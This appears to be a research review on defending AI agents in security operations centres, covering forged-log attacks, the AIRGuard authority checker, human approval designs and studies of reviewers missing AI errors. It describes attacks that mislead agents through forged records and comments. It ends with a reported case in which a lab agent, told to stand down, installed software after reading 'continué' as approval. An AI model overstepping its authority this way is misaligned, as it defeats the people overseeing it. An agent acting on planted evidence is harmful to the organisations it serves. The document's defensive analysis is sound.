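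In the third attack, someone misused a valid account. The agent proposed blocking the attacker's address four times but never proposed disabling the account. Koutidis and colleagues regard this error as contained, because the action was on the list. But a person with a stolen password can log in from another address, so the phisher in the finance case would still have access. None of the 41 actions ran because the system was set to require manual approval, so the test didn't measure the damage a wrong choice could do.

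Suppose an intruder with administrator rights on a workstation forges its login records to show hundreds of failed attempts from 10.0.4.20, the address of the company's uncompromised backup server. The guardrail detects instructions, and the records contain none, so it doesn't flag them. The agent concludes that the backup server is attacking the workstation and proposes blocking its address.

| Check | What the software finds | Result |
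|---|---|---|
| Is the action on the list? | Blocking an IP address is one of the six actions | Pass |
| Does the argument have the right form? | 10.0.4.20 is a valid IP address | Pass |
| Is the finished command permitted? | It uses an approved firewall program and has no special characters | Pass |

If the SOC applies the block across the company, the company's computers refuse connections from the backup server and backups stop. An intruder planning to encrypt the company's files for ransom would want this. Koutidis and colleagues list actions against harmless targets among the threats they consider and present the argument check as the defence, but this check examines only the target's form.

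A further check could require independent evidence before blocking any server on a list of important ones. Here, logs from the backup server or nearby network equipment would show that it had made no such connections. Collecting this evidence would take time, which would help an intruder who really had taken over the backup server.

### Checking authority at the moment of action

An agent can take a permitted action that nobody authorised. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a program that checks each tool call before it runs, on the principle that "data can inform; only authority can authorize".

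AIRGuard translates the call into a standard description of the action, its target, its expected effect and the document or tool result that prompted it. It then compares that description with a record of who granted authority, to whom, for which actions and targets, and for how long. The user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can grant authority, but a web page or a tool's output can't. A single step may have narrower authority than the whole task, but it can't have wider authority.

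For sensitive actions, AIRGuard also estimates the risk, for example by inspecting a script before the agent runs it. A low risk estimate isn't enough to allow an action the agent has no authority to take. AIRGuard then allows the action, records it for audit, asks the user, inspects further, runs the action in isolation, or blocks it. It also keeps a history of earlier steps, so it can stop an agent that reads a password and then tries to send data out. In the finance case, a forged comment from the head of IT couldn't authorise the agent to give the analyst's account more access.

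Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on general agent tasks, not security telemetry. AgentTrap has 91 attacks, many of them hidden in instructions and scripts that extend an agent's abilities, and 50 harmless tasks. DTAP-150 has 100 attacks and 50 harmless tasks in programming, file management, finance, law and telecommunications. Each cell in the table gives the result without a defence, then the result with AIRGuard.

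| Model | AgentTrap: attacks succeeded | AgentTrap: harmless tasks completed | DTAP-150: attacks succeeded | DTAP-150: harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% → 3.3% | 88% → 84% | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2% → 8.8% | 94% → 90% | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% → 9.9% | 94% → 94% | 27% → 3% | 90% → 78% |

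With the guard, attack success fell for every model, although the drop for GPT-5.4-mini on AgentTrap, from 12 attacks to 8, could be due to chance. Agents also completed fewer harmless tasks, most of all on DTAP-150, where completion fell by 11 to 18 percentage points. A similar loss in a SOC could mean that the guard delayed justified containment. ARGUS, a rival defence that checks whether trustworthy evidence supports each decision, was more restrictive, and agents using it completed only 52% to 60% of the harmless tasks in DTAP-150.

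Most of AIRGuard's protection came from enforcing its policy with separate software. When Qin and colleagues only put the policy in GPT-5.4-mini's prompt, attack success on DTAP-150 fell from 22% to 17%. The full program cut it to 4%. Pandey and Bhujang likewise treat the prompt defences they tried on security logs as baselines, not complete protection. Of the 17 AgentTrap attacks that still succeeded against the two GPT models with AIRGuard, 11 succeeded because the program didn't classify the decisive action as harmful.

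In one AgentTrap case involving misleading content, the attack was meant to make the agent publish an authoritative ranking of suppliers based on low-trust documents. AIRGuard blocked the agent's first attempt to read a supplier file but let it read seven other procurement documents. The attack failed because the agent never produced the ranking, but AIRGuard had interrupted the task without establishing whether the documents were true.

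False facts would be a greater problem in a SOC, where an agent may have standing authority to isolate compromised machines. If forged records make a healthy workstation look compromised, the agent could isolate it without exceeding that authority. A false login history could instead lead the agent to close the finance alert. A guard that checks only changes to computers and accounts would miss this decision, because closing an alert runs no command on the workstation. To cover this case, the SOC would have to set specific evidence and permission requirements for closing alerts.

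## Where should a human decide, and what should the human see?

A person might still recognise a false explanation that gets past the technical defences, if the SOC asks them in time and shows them more than the agent's account of the case.

A SOC can require one person's approval before the agent acts, require two people's approval, let the agent act while someone watches and can stop it, or review its decisions afterwards. The table compares how each arrangement handles an error caused by an attacker.

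| Arrangement | What it can prevent | What it can only repair | Delay to containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person approves | Wrong actions that need approval, such as isolating a healthy server | Wrongly closed alerts, unless closing also needs approval | Time to reach a person, plus time to check |
| Two people approve | The same, even if an attacker controls one approver's account | The same | Usually longer than for one |
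| A person monitors and can stop the agent | Later steps in a series of wrong actions | The first wrong action, and any that finishes before the person notices | None |
| A person reviews afterwards | Repeats of the same deception | Everything the agent has already done | None |

An approver reviews only what the agent proposes. If a forged note leads the agent to treat an alert as harmless, the agent proposes no containment and the approver never sees the case. A SOC could also require approval for closing alerts, but the mean in Kohgadai's survey was nearly 1,000 alerts a day, which would take about 50 hours to check at three minutes each. The SOC could reduce this work by requiring approval only when the agent's reason for closing an alert depends on text that the suspect or an outsider could have written. Software could apply this rule if the SOC had already marked the fields that outsiders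 can write to, as AIOpsShield does.

A second approver helps most when an attacker may have stolen the first approver's account. It also helps with honest mistakes, but only if the two people check independently. Suppose each approver misses a deception 30% of the time. Two independent approvers would both miss it 9% of the time, but two who read the same misleading summary might both miss it nearly 30% of the time. Requiring two approvals also makes it more likely that a justified containment request is refused. If each approver independently refuses 10% of justified requests, 19% of them fail.

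The extra delay depends on how the SOC requests approval. Suppose approvers respond independently and their response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten minutes, so many replies are quick and a few are very slow. Asking two people one after the other then takes 20 minutes on average, and asking both at once takes 15. Asking four people and accepting the first two answers takes about six minutes. This is faster than waiting for one named person, which takes ten, but slower than accepting the first answer from the four, which takes two and a half.

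Monitoring adds no delay, but the agent may finish before anyone can react. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries warn that agents can outpace the people monitoring them. AgentSOC, for example, took half a second to choose a response, too fast for a person watching to stop it from wrongly isolating one machine. That person could still stop it before it isolated a whole department one machine at a time.

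The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, this may mean cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the model as well as stopping its process. But when a defending agent is halted, the machines it has isolated stay isolated, and a real intruder no longer faces an automated defence. An attacker might deliberately provoke a halt by making the agent visibly misbehave.

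Reviewing alerts after they are closed is the least laborious way to find wrong closures, but it finds them late. If a person checks a random 5% of closed alerts, a single alert that an attacker has prepared has a 5% chance of being checked. If the attacker uses the same trick on 20 alerts, the chance that at least one is checked rises to 64%. Random sampling is therefore better at detecting a repeated trick than at stopping one well-prepared intrusion.

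### Matching approval to harm and reversibility

The six agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend requiring a person's approval for actions where errors would have serious consequences, such as resetting systems, opening outgoing network connections and deleting critical records. They also recommend quarantining any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

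In one of their scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has broad write access, so it does both. Nothing in the request is technically unusual, but a rule that always holds log deletions for review would stop the log deletion without anyone having to detect the deception.

The agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and having a person also approve those with high stakes. Agreement among the agents adds little if they all read the same forged records, so requiring each agent to use records from a different machine would strengthen the check.

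The agencies also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. AgentSOC asks for approval when the projected business impact is high, so an attacker who lowered the recorded impact of isolating a server could remove both the warning and the approval step. Requiring approval for a fixed list of critical servers would be harder to bypass with false claims.

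The next table applies the agencies' criteria to a SOC. The choices are illustrative, and the two-person rule is stricter than anything the agencies ask for.

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can the SOC undo it? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more logs | Little | Nothing to undo | Agent acts, person samples |
| Isolate a workstation | One employee can't work | Yes, within minutes | Agent acts, person monitors |
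| Isolate a critical server | A service stops | The connection, but not the lost work | One person approves |
| Wipe a machine or delete logs | Evidence disappears | Only from copies | Two people approve |
| Close an alert because of an outsider's text | An intruder continues | The closure, but not the theft of data | One person approves |
| Add an exception to an alert rule | Later attacks raise no alert | The exception, but not the missed attacks | One person approves, with an expiry date |

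Closing an alert or adding an exception is technically easy to undo, but an intruder can do harm before anyone undoes it. A SOC that looked only at the command might let the agent do both on its own.

The joint guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which excludes isolating a critical server. Yet in a statement of 24 July about the intrusion at Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said that agents could become a powerful "force multiplier" for defenders. It recommended starting with lower-risk uses and expanding an agent's autonomy as confidence grows. A SOC can follow both by starting with agents that only investigate, then letting them isolate workstations, while still requiring human approval to isolate servers. But neither document specifies what error rate would justify giving an agent more autonomy.

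### Advice and binding rules

Nearly all of this is advice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) presented the joint guidance of 1 May as recommendations. The NCSC's own interim advice, published on 20 August, distinguishes agents with a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. It recommends human oversight backed by technical controls for higher-risk uses. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace the interim advice.

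The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is writing guidelines that address cyber defence more directly. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) devote one of three focus areas to AI-enabled defence. The December 2025 text is a preliminary draft that NIST released for public comment, so it isn't binding. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the draft emphasises human oversight of actions taken through AI and extends supply-chain checks to the provenance and integrity of data. The two are connected because a person can't oversee a decision well without knowing where its evidence came from.

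The strictest wording is in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, which extends the Australian government's technical standard for AI and is written for government agencies, not private companies. Under the addendum, oversight "must" follow a human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop model, which excludes agents that nobody supervises. The word "must" doesn't establish what penalty, if any, an agency faces for a breach. The addendum also accepts monitoring as an alternative to approval, so it doesn't settle who should decide whether to isolate a server.

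A private SOC can make any of these recommendations compulsory through its own policy or its contract with a supplier. It then needs to name the people responsible. In advice reprinted by New Business, the NCSC asks organisations to decide, before they connect an agent to real systems, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The NCSC adds that these people need the power and the incentive to intervene. If a manager blames an analyst for every outage but never for letting an intrusion continue, the analyst has a reason to refuse containment whatever the evidence.

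### What the reviewer needs

A deceived agent can write as confident a summary as one that has reasoned correctly from accurate records. The summary is therefore very weak evidence of whether someone deceived the agent, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. An approver who reads only the summary learns what the agent believes but gets almost no help in deciding whether to believe it.

The summary can also make the deception harder to see. The agent may summarise a comment forged in the head of IT's name as "access approved by the head of IT", which presents a claim as fact and leaves out the account that posted it. Accurate details that the agent adds, like the version number in the AIOpsDoom example, can make a false diagnosis look well checked.

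To check the agent's conclusion, a reviewer needs the original wording of the few records it depends on, with the name of each field and the system that stored it. The screen should also show who could have written or changed each record. The reviewer also needs the strongest evidence against the conclusion and the likely effect of being wrong in either direction. For example, a reviewer may decide differently about isolating a server after learning that it runs the payroll and that payday is tomorrow.

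The agencies recommend that agents show where the key parts of an answer came from, and that logs record the tools the agent used and the information it retrieved. References written by the agent won't be enough, since even the best model in APTInvestBench often failed to cite the records that proved an action. An agent that has accepted a false explanation may also select the records that support it. Ordinary software should therefore attach the records and run a few fixed searches, such as one for an authenticated change record or one for traffic recorded by equipment outside the suspect machine.

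Reviewers should be able to open the full logs, but the logs should not fill the first screen. The agencies point out that agents' logs can be huge, repetitive and loosely structured, and a reviewer with five minutes cannot read thousands of records.

### Confirming an instruction through another channel

Telemetry can't settle some claims, for example that a manager approved tonight's work. Out-of-band verification means checking such a claim through a separately authenticated channel, so that controlling the channel that carried the claim doesn't by itself give an attacker control of the check. If an instruction arrives in a ticket, the SOC might call the supposed author on a number already in the staff directory.

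The analyst should place the call herself, since an incoming call proves little, and the number must not come from the ticket. NIST's draft, as quoted in Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), warns that staff may face AI-enabled phishing and deepfakes, so a familiar voice isn't proof of identity either. An open question such as "What work do you have planned tonight?" is better than "Did you approve the migration?", to which a distracted manager might just say yes.

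Checking an instruction in a second application may not be an independent check. If the same stolen password opens the ticket system, email and chat, the attacker can confirm his own instruction in all three. Agents in *Agents of Chaos* made this mistake when they asked a possibly compromised Discord account about a suspicious email.

A digital signature can partly replace the telephone call when messages pass between programs. The agencies recommend that organisations require signatures on authorised commands and check that messages are fresh, so that an attacker can't record a genuine instruction and replay it later. After a telephone call or a signature check, the SOC still has to establish that the claim is true and that its author had the authority to make it.

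### A false maintenance notice

In this invented case, an intruder logs in to a database engineer's account on a Saturday night. At 01:52 he uses it to post a comment in the ticket system, signed with the head of infrastructure's name. He writes that the finance database will be migrated from 02:00 to 05:00 and asks the SOC to leave the server connected.

At 02:04 the server starts sending 50 megabytes a minute to an outside address. The firewall raises an alert, and by 02:08 the agent has found the comment and written its summary: "Planned migration, approved by infrastructure. Keep the server connected and close the alert."

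This SOC doesn't let an agent attribute outgoing traffic from a critical server to maintenance without an authenticated change record. The software finds none, so it blocks the server's external connections, leaves its internal connections open for finance staff, and calls the analyst on duty. She sees the following.

| Evidence | Who could have written it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The comment announcing the migration | Anyone using the engineer's account | Maintenance, if the comment is true |
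| The ticket system's record of which account posted it | The ticket system | The head of infrastructure didn't post it from his own account |
| No authenticated change record | Creating one takes a verified login and a manager's approval | Probably not maintenance |
| A login to the engineer's account at 01:31 from an unfamiliar computer | The login server | Someone may have stolen the account |
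| Data going to a new outside address | The firewall | Either migration or theft |

The screen also tells her that a continued block would delay a real migration, while reconnecting the server could expose the company's financial records.

She calls the head of infrastructure on his number in the staff directory and gets no answer. She tries again at 02:31, and he says he has no work planned. She refuses the request to leave the server connected, isolates it completely and disables the engineer's account. About 200 megabytes of data left the server before the block. If the server had stayed connected until the call, about 1,350 megabytes would have left.

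The audit record should let someone else reconstruct the decision without relying on anyone's memory. It would contain:

- the original comment, the account that posted it and the time
- everything the agent retrieved, its recommendation and the version of its model
- the rule that triggered the block
- the number the analyst called, the time of each call and the answer
- her decision, her reasons and the commands that followed
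- the earlier firewall settings and the steps for restoring them

The agent mustn't be able to edit this record. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to logs, and the NCSC recommends making logs immutable where possible. The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from those of human users. Otherwise an investigator couldn't tell whether the analyst or the agent had issued a command. But a separate identity isn't enough. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker misuses a trusted purchasing agent, and the audit logs look legitimate because the agent itself carried out the actions.

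If the head of infrastructure had confirmed the migration and the data's owner had approved it, the analyst could have restored the saved firewall settings, causing an interruption of just over 23 minutes. Because the head of infrastructure denied the migration, restoration has to wait until staff have removed the intruder's access and checked the server. They should also mark the comment as false and correct every summary that relied on it, though nobody can reverse the loss of the 200 megabytes.

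The *Agentic AI addendum* also calls for rollback and a return to the last known safe state. That state must predate the deception, and staff must be able to restore it without help from the agent or the isolated machine. The alias2-mini agent, for example, removed the route for undoing its change when it locked itself out of its own computer.

### The dispute over speed

The strongest argument for letting agents contain intrusions without human approval is that intruders keep spreading while the agent waits. At the pace of the 84-minute takeover in Balassone and colleagues' tests, an intruder would take over about two more machines during a 20-minute wait. Intruders can also choose to attack at night, when approvals are slowest.

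The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, lists automated mitigation and response among the ways AI could help defenders. SecurityWeek's *‘Mythos-Ready’ Security* reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has called on security chiefs to prepare for models that shorten the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation. Faster exploitation is mainly a reason to patch faster, but it also means that defenders will more often face an intruder before they have a patch, when containment is the only quick response.

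The opposing argument is that an attacker can make a critical server look compromised and so get a fast agent to cause an outage. This is a realistic risk, since the models in OpenSec often took containment action against harmless targets. The NCSC suggests that organisations first run autonomous agents during office hours, when more people can watch, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This is sensible for a new agent, but nights and weekends are when autonomy would help most.

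Much of the disagreement comes down to a few quantities. Let p be the chance that a proposed containment is right, D the harm if it is wrong, and s the share of wrong containments that the approver stops. Let c be the loss per minute while a real intruder remains active, and t the delay in minutes. If approvers never refuse a justified containment, approval is worthwhile on average when:

(1 − p) × s × D > p × c × t

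Suppose the agent is right 70% of the time, approvers stop half of its wrong containments, and an active intruder causes 2 units of harm a minute. Using the earlier illustrative figures, wrongly containing a workstation causes 40 units of harm and wrongly containing a critical server causes 240. Approval is then worth waiting for if it takes less than about 4 minutes for the workstation or 26 minutes for the server. If approvers read only the summary and stop 10% of wrong containments, the limit for the server falls to about 5 minutes. Approval without good evidence can therefore be worse than no approval, because the delay gives an intruder time to do more harm while approvers stop few wrong containments.

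These averages hold only if nobody is choosing the cases. An attacker who wants the server disconnected will prepare the evidence for that server, so the agent's usual 70% doesn't apply to it. This is a reason to require human approval for the most valuable targets, even when the averages don't justify it.

### Containing first and checking at once

Temporary containment can reduce both risks. The agent applies a restriction that a person can quickly reverse, and the person checks the evidence while the restriction is in force. *SENTINEL-RL* is one design that allows this. The block in the maintenance case is an example of a narrow restriction, since it stops outgoing data without stopping the finance department's work.

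If wrongful containment costs d per minute instead of a fixed amount, containing during the check costs (1 − p) × d × t on average, and leaving the machine connected costs p × c × t. The length of the check cancels out, so containing first is better when:

p ÷ (1 − p) > d ÷ c

If a minute of wrongful containment does as much harm as a minute of intrusion, the agent should contain first whenever an attack is more likely than not. A narrow restriction does less harm when applied wrongly, so the agent can act on weaker evidence, provided the restriction still stops the harm from the intrusion.

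The calculation fails where even a short interruption does lasting damage, as it might in a hospital or halfway through a payment run. It also treats each restriction separately, but an attacker could trigger a new one every few minutes and turn short blocks into a long outage. A limit on how many machines an agent may restrict at once would contain that damage, although an intruder could use up the limit with false signals before moving to the real target. When the agent reaches the limit, it should call a person instead of doing nothing.

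The SOC also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. If the restriction expires, the intruder only has to wait. If it stays in place, a false alarm on a Saturday night can cause a two-day outage. The agencies' general advice is that an uncertain agent should stop and escalate to a person, but this doesn't settle whether the firewall should reconnect the server. The owner of each critical service should make that choice in advance. An archive can stay offline until Monday, while a system that hospital staff need may have to be reconnected under close monitoring.

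## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Human approval protects a SOC only if the approver notices when the agent is wrong. In the closest available experiment, when an agent wrongly cleared an email, security analysts accepted its verdict 46% of the time. Analysts who judged such emails without the agent wrongly cleared 17% of them.

### A trial with security analysts

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 security analysts sort emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing. Each analyst judged 25 emails using screenshots, message text and cleaned copies of any attachments. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the Security Copilot Phishing Triage Agent used in the trial.

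Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The 52 in the control group worked without the agent. Another 56 saw its verdict on each email and could open a short explanation. The other 59 received the emails in the agent's order, with suspected phishing first, but didn't know that the agent had set it.

The agent had classified every email in the study correctly, so the researchers created errors by reversing some verdicts and attaching explanations that didn't obviously conflict with the emails. For example, a phishing email imitating Microsoft 365 came with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each queue contained one malicious email that the agent appeared to clear and one harmless email that it appeared to call malicious. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

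The table shows how often analysts misjudged each type of email.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts without the agent | Analysts who saw the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 18% | 12% |
| Malicious, wrong | 48% | 54% |
| Not malicious, correct | 35% | 14% |
| Not malicious, wrong | 17% | 46% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. A "not malicious" verdict made analysts 21 percentage points more likely to clear an email when the verdict was correct and 29 points more likely when it was wrong, so they showed no sign of telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. Following the verdict was reasonable on average, because 19 of the 20 "not malicious" verdicts in each queue were correct, but an attacker can work to make his own email the one that wrongly gets this verdict.

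Analysts who saw the verdicts spent 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 minutes for the control group. (Bono labels these times as seconds, but they match the totals only if they are minutes.) They finished the whole queue in 50.5 minutes, while the control group took 56.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

Bono concludes that analysts needn't review emails the agent has cleared, since they mostly agree with it, and Microsoft's product already closes such emails automatically. But the analysts still caught 54% of the emails the agent had wrongly cleared, all of which automatic closure would have missed. Automatic closure may be efficient when the agent's errors are accidental, but it removes the last check against an attacker who has prepared an email to fool the agent.

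The 46% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, because each analyst saw only one false all-clear. The emails also weren't written to deceive the agent. A deliberately deceptive email might be more convincing to people too, or it might contain text aimed at a model, which an analyst would find odd.

The other studies of security triage provide less evidence about wrong advice. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 analysts and 12 graduate students classified 16 simulated alerts with AI recommendations. Accuracy was 65% when the screen showed only the AI's confidence, 71% with a written rationale, 78% when participants could see what would change the recommendation, and 82% with confidence and an optional rationale. Participants decided fastest with the written rationale, in 16.7 seconds on average, and novices sometimes accepted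 it uncritically. This is a concern for SOCs because an agent's summary is a written rationale. But Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, doesn't report separate results for wrong recommendations or compare aided with unaided work.

Reviewers also have to use explanations to benefit from them. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* cites a study in which analysts made little use of a deployed explanation tool, which didn't improve their accuracy. Summaries can leave out what a reviewer needs even when nobody has tampered with them. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites research with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automated summaries often omitted critical details or introduced errors.

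### Advice that someone has corrupted

No published study appears to have asked security analysts to review advice that an attacker had corrupted. A few experiments have simulated such an attack with participants who were not security analysts, so their results are only indirect evidence about analysts in a SOC.

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people who weren't security professionals to set up a work laptop with a chatbot's help. For the last two of five tasks, the researchers secretly switched to a model trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. Eight participants followed all the bad advice, four followed some, and none realised that someone had compromised the chatbot. Some distrusted the advice but followed it because they didn't know what else to do. A reviewer may likewise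 doubt an agent's proposal but approve it because they don't have an alternative.

In *Beware EviLLM* (2026), 21 participants wrote code with an assistant that the researchers had altered to insert two kinds of vulnerability. Seventeen submitted code containing both. Only two reported anything odd, and one blamed text left on the clipboard. Noticing an error doesn't necessarily lead a reviewer to suspect an attack, so a SOC might correct one bad recommendation and keep using the compromised agent.

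People can miss an agent's errors even when they are trying to check its work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. The instructions warned that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A SOC therefore can't rely on approvers to say they are unsure when they have missed an error.

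Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants took an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. This doesn't show that more time would have helped, because finding a defect creates extra work.

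### Automation bias, fatigue and loss of skill

Reviewers can miss errors because of the agent's advice, because of their workload, or because they no longer know how to do the task. These causes often occur together but need different remedies.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, can affect even a skilled reviewer at the start of a shift. Bono's trial measured its effect fairly directly by comparing analysts who saw a false verdict with analysts who saw none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. An approval screen that requires one click to accept but a written reason to refuse would therefore encourage approval.

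Automation bias may be weaker among experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. The four that found none all used experts on realistic tasks, while many of the other nine used online workers with little reason to be careful. But Bono's participants were security analysts doing a realistic task for performance-related pay, and they still followed the false all-clears. So expertise and incentives don't remove the bias, at least in phishing triage.

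Alert fatigue comes from handling too many alerts, most of them unimportant, and it can occur without any AI. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) attributes it to the number of alerts, their uneven quality and missing context. An agent can reduce fatigue by removing false alarms, or add to it by sending many approval requests. The practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* said that as they delegated more to language models, they worried less about false alarms and more about missing attacks because they relied too much on the models.

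Pressure can also make people delegate work to a system they trust less. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 participants, mostly students, through a 24-hour hacking contest. Teams gave the AI larger parts of the work as the contest went on, but participants reported less trust in its output afterwards than before. Analysts' stated trust in an agent may therefore be a poor guide to how closely they check it during a busy shift.

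Loss of skill develops more slowly. An analyst who only approves an agent's conclusions gets less practice at reading logs and may eventually be unable to spot a false conclusion, even when rested and given plenty of time. Neither a shorter queue nor a warning about automation bias would help this analyst. Bono's trial can't show whether this happens, because each analyst spent only about an hour on the task.

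### The case that agents weaken their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. Repeated approval requests wear down the overseer's attention. Agents produce plans and records faster than anyone can read them, so the overseer loses track of what the agent is doing. And because the agent does the work, the overseer gets less practice at the skills needed to judge it. Similarly, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare cases when they have to take over.

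Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired overseers tend to approve plans that are confident and easy to skim. Developers may then treat those approvals as a sign of success when they train a model, which would favour such plans whether or not they were correct.

This position paper reviews other research and reports no new experiment. Its most relevant evidence is a study of experienced developers who trusted an agent's plan to predict what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other evidence is further from security work, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The evidence makes a good case that oversight often fails, but a weaker one that overseeing agents causes lasting damage. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between participants' experience with agents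 and their ability to fix silent defects, although a single session with 36 people could easily miss a gradual loss of skill.

Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies:

- reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's
- the software asks what assumption an approval depends on
- the agent groups related actions so that a person can review them together
- reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly work without AI
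- the reviewer is someone who doesn't benefit from approving the action, and managers don't reward the number of approvals

Having analysts record their own judgement before seeing the agent's most directly addresses the error in Bono's trial, since analysts who never saw the false all-clear made far fewer mistakes on those emails. But this would take up time the agent is meant to save, and the unaided analysts also called 35% of the ordinary harmless emails malicious. A SOC might reserve this step for cases where a false all-clear would be especially harmful.

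Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations still depend on an attentive reader and can be false, as in Bono's trial.

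The third objection is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such models and that failures are inevitable when agents act among people with conflicting needs. Forged records could also mislead a well-aligned agent.

### Reviewing 1,000 proposed actions

In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of which result from deception. Reviewing all 1,000 at three minutes each takes 50 hours. A reviewer who catches 70% of the 20 still lets 6 through, and one who catches 30% lets 14 through.

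Suppose the SOC instead reviews only the 100 actions that are hardest to reverse and spends ten minutes on each, which takes 16 hours and 40 minutes in total. Assume the extra time raises the reviewers' catch rate to 90%. The number of deceptive actions they catch then depends on how many of the 20 are among the 100 reviewed.

| Actions reviewed | Review time | Deceptive actions reviewed | Share caught | Deceptive actions let through |
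|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 h | 20 | 70% | 6 |
| All 1,000 | 50 h | 20 | 30% | 14 |
| The hardest 100 to reverse | 16 h 40 min | 2 | 90% | 18.2 |
| The hardest 100 to reverse | 16 h 40 min | 15 | 90% | 6.5 |

If deception is spread evenly, 18 of the 20 deceptive actions are among the 900 that nobody reviews, so even a perfect reviewer of the other 100 can't stop them. Selective review can still be worthwhile if those 18 do little damage. If a deceptive action does 50 units of harm when it is among the 100 and 2 units otherwise, selective review leaves 46 units of harm. Reviewing everything leaves about 41 if the reviewer catches 70% of deceptive actions, and about 95 if the reviewer catches 30%. Selective review therefore does almost as well as full review at the 70% catch rate, in a third of the time, and much better than full review at the 30% rate.

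The remaining risk is larger if the 900 unreviewed actions include some that are easy to reverse but harmful while they last, such as an exception that hides an intruder's alerts. The 18 deceptive actions could also belong to one attack and do far more damage together than separately. An attacker who can influence the ranking can try to move an action out of the reviewed 100. *ALIBI* (2026), a study of deceptive text in malware, describes a similar effect in triage, where lowering a verdict from "malicious" to "suspicious" moves a file down the analyst's queue even if the model never calls it harmless. This is another reason to use fixed rules, rather than the agent's judgment, to select which actions a person reviews.

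The SOC could use some of the time it saves to check a random sample of the 900. Checking 90 of them for three minutes each takes four and a half hours. If the reviewer catches 70% of the deceptive actions in the sample, they have about a 73% chance of finding at least one of the 18. Finding one would prompt a search for others, although some might already have done their damage.

### An agent that took "continue" as permission

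*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a case in which a person and a second model both supervised an agent. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and handled daily operations for a university laboratory. It recommended installing a software tool, but an oversight agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 objected, and the lead researcher agreed to wait. The oversight agent told the first agent to stand down, and the first agent acknowledged the message.

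Six hours later, after forwarding an article about the tool for discussion, the researcher asked the agent for its insights. The agent presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. The researcher replied "continué", their usual way of saying "keep talking". The agent answered "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and began installing it at once.

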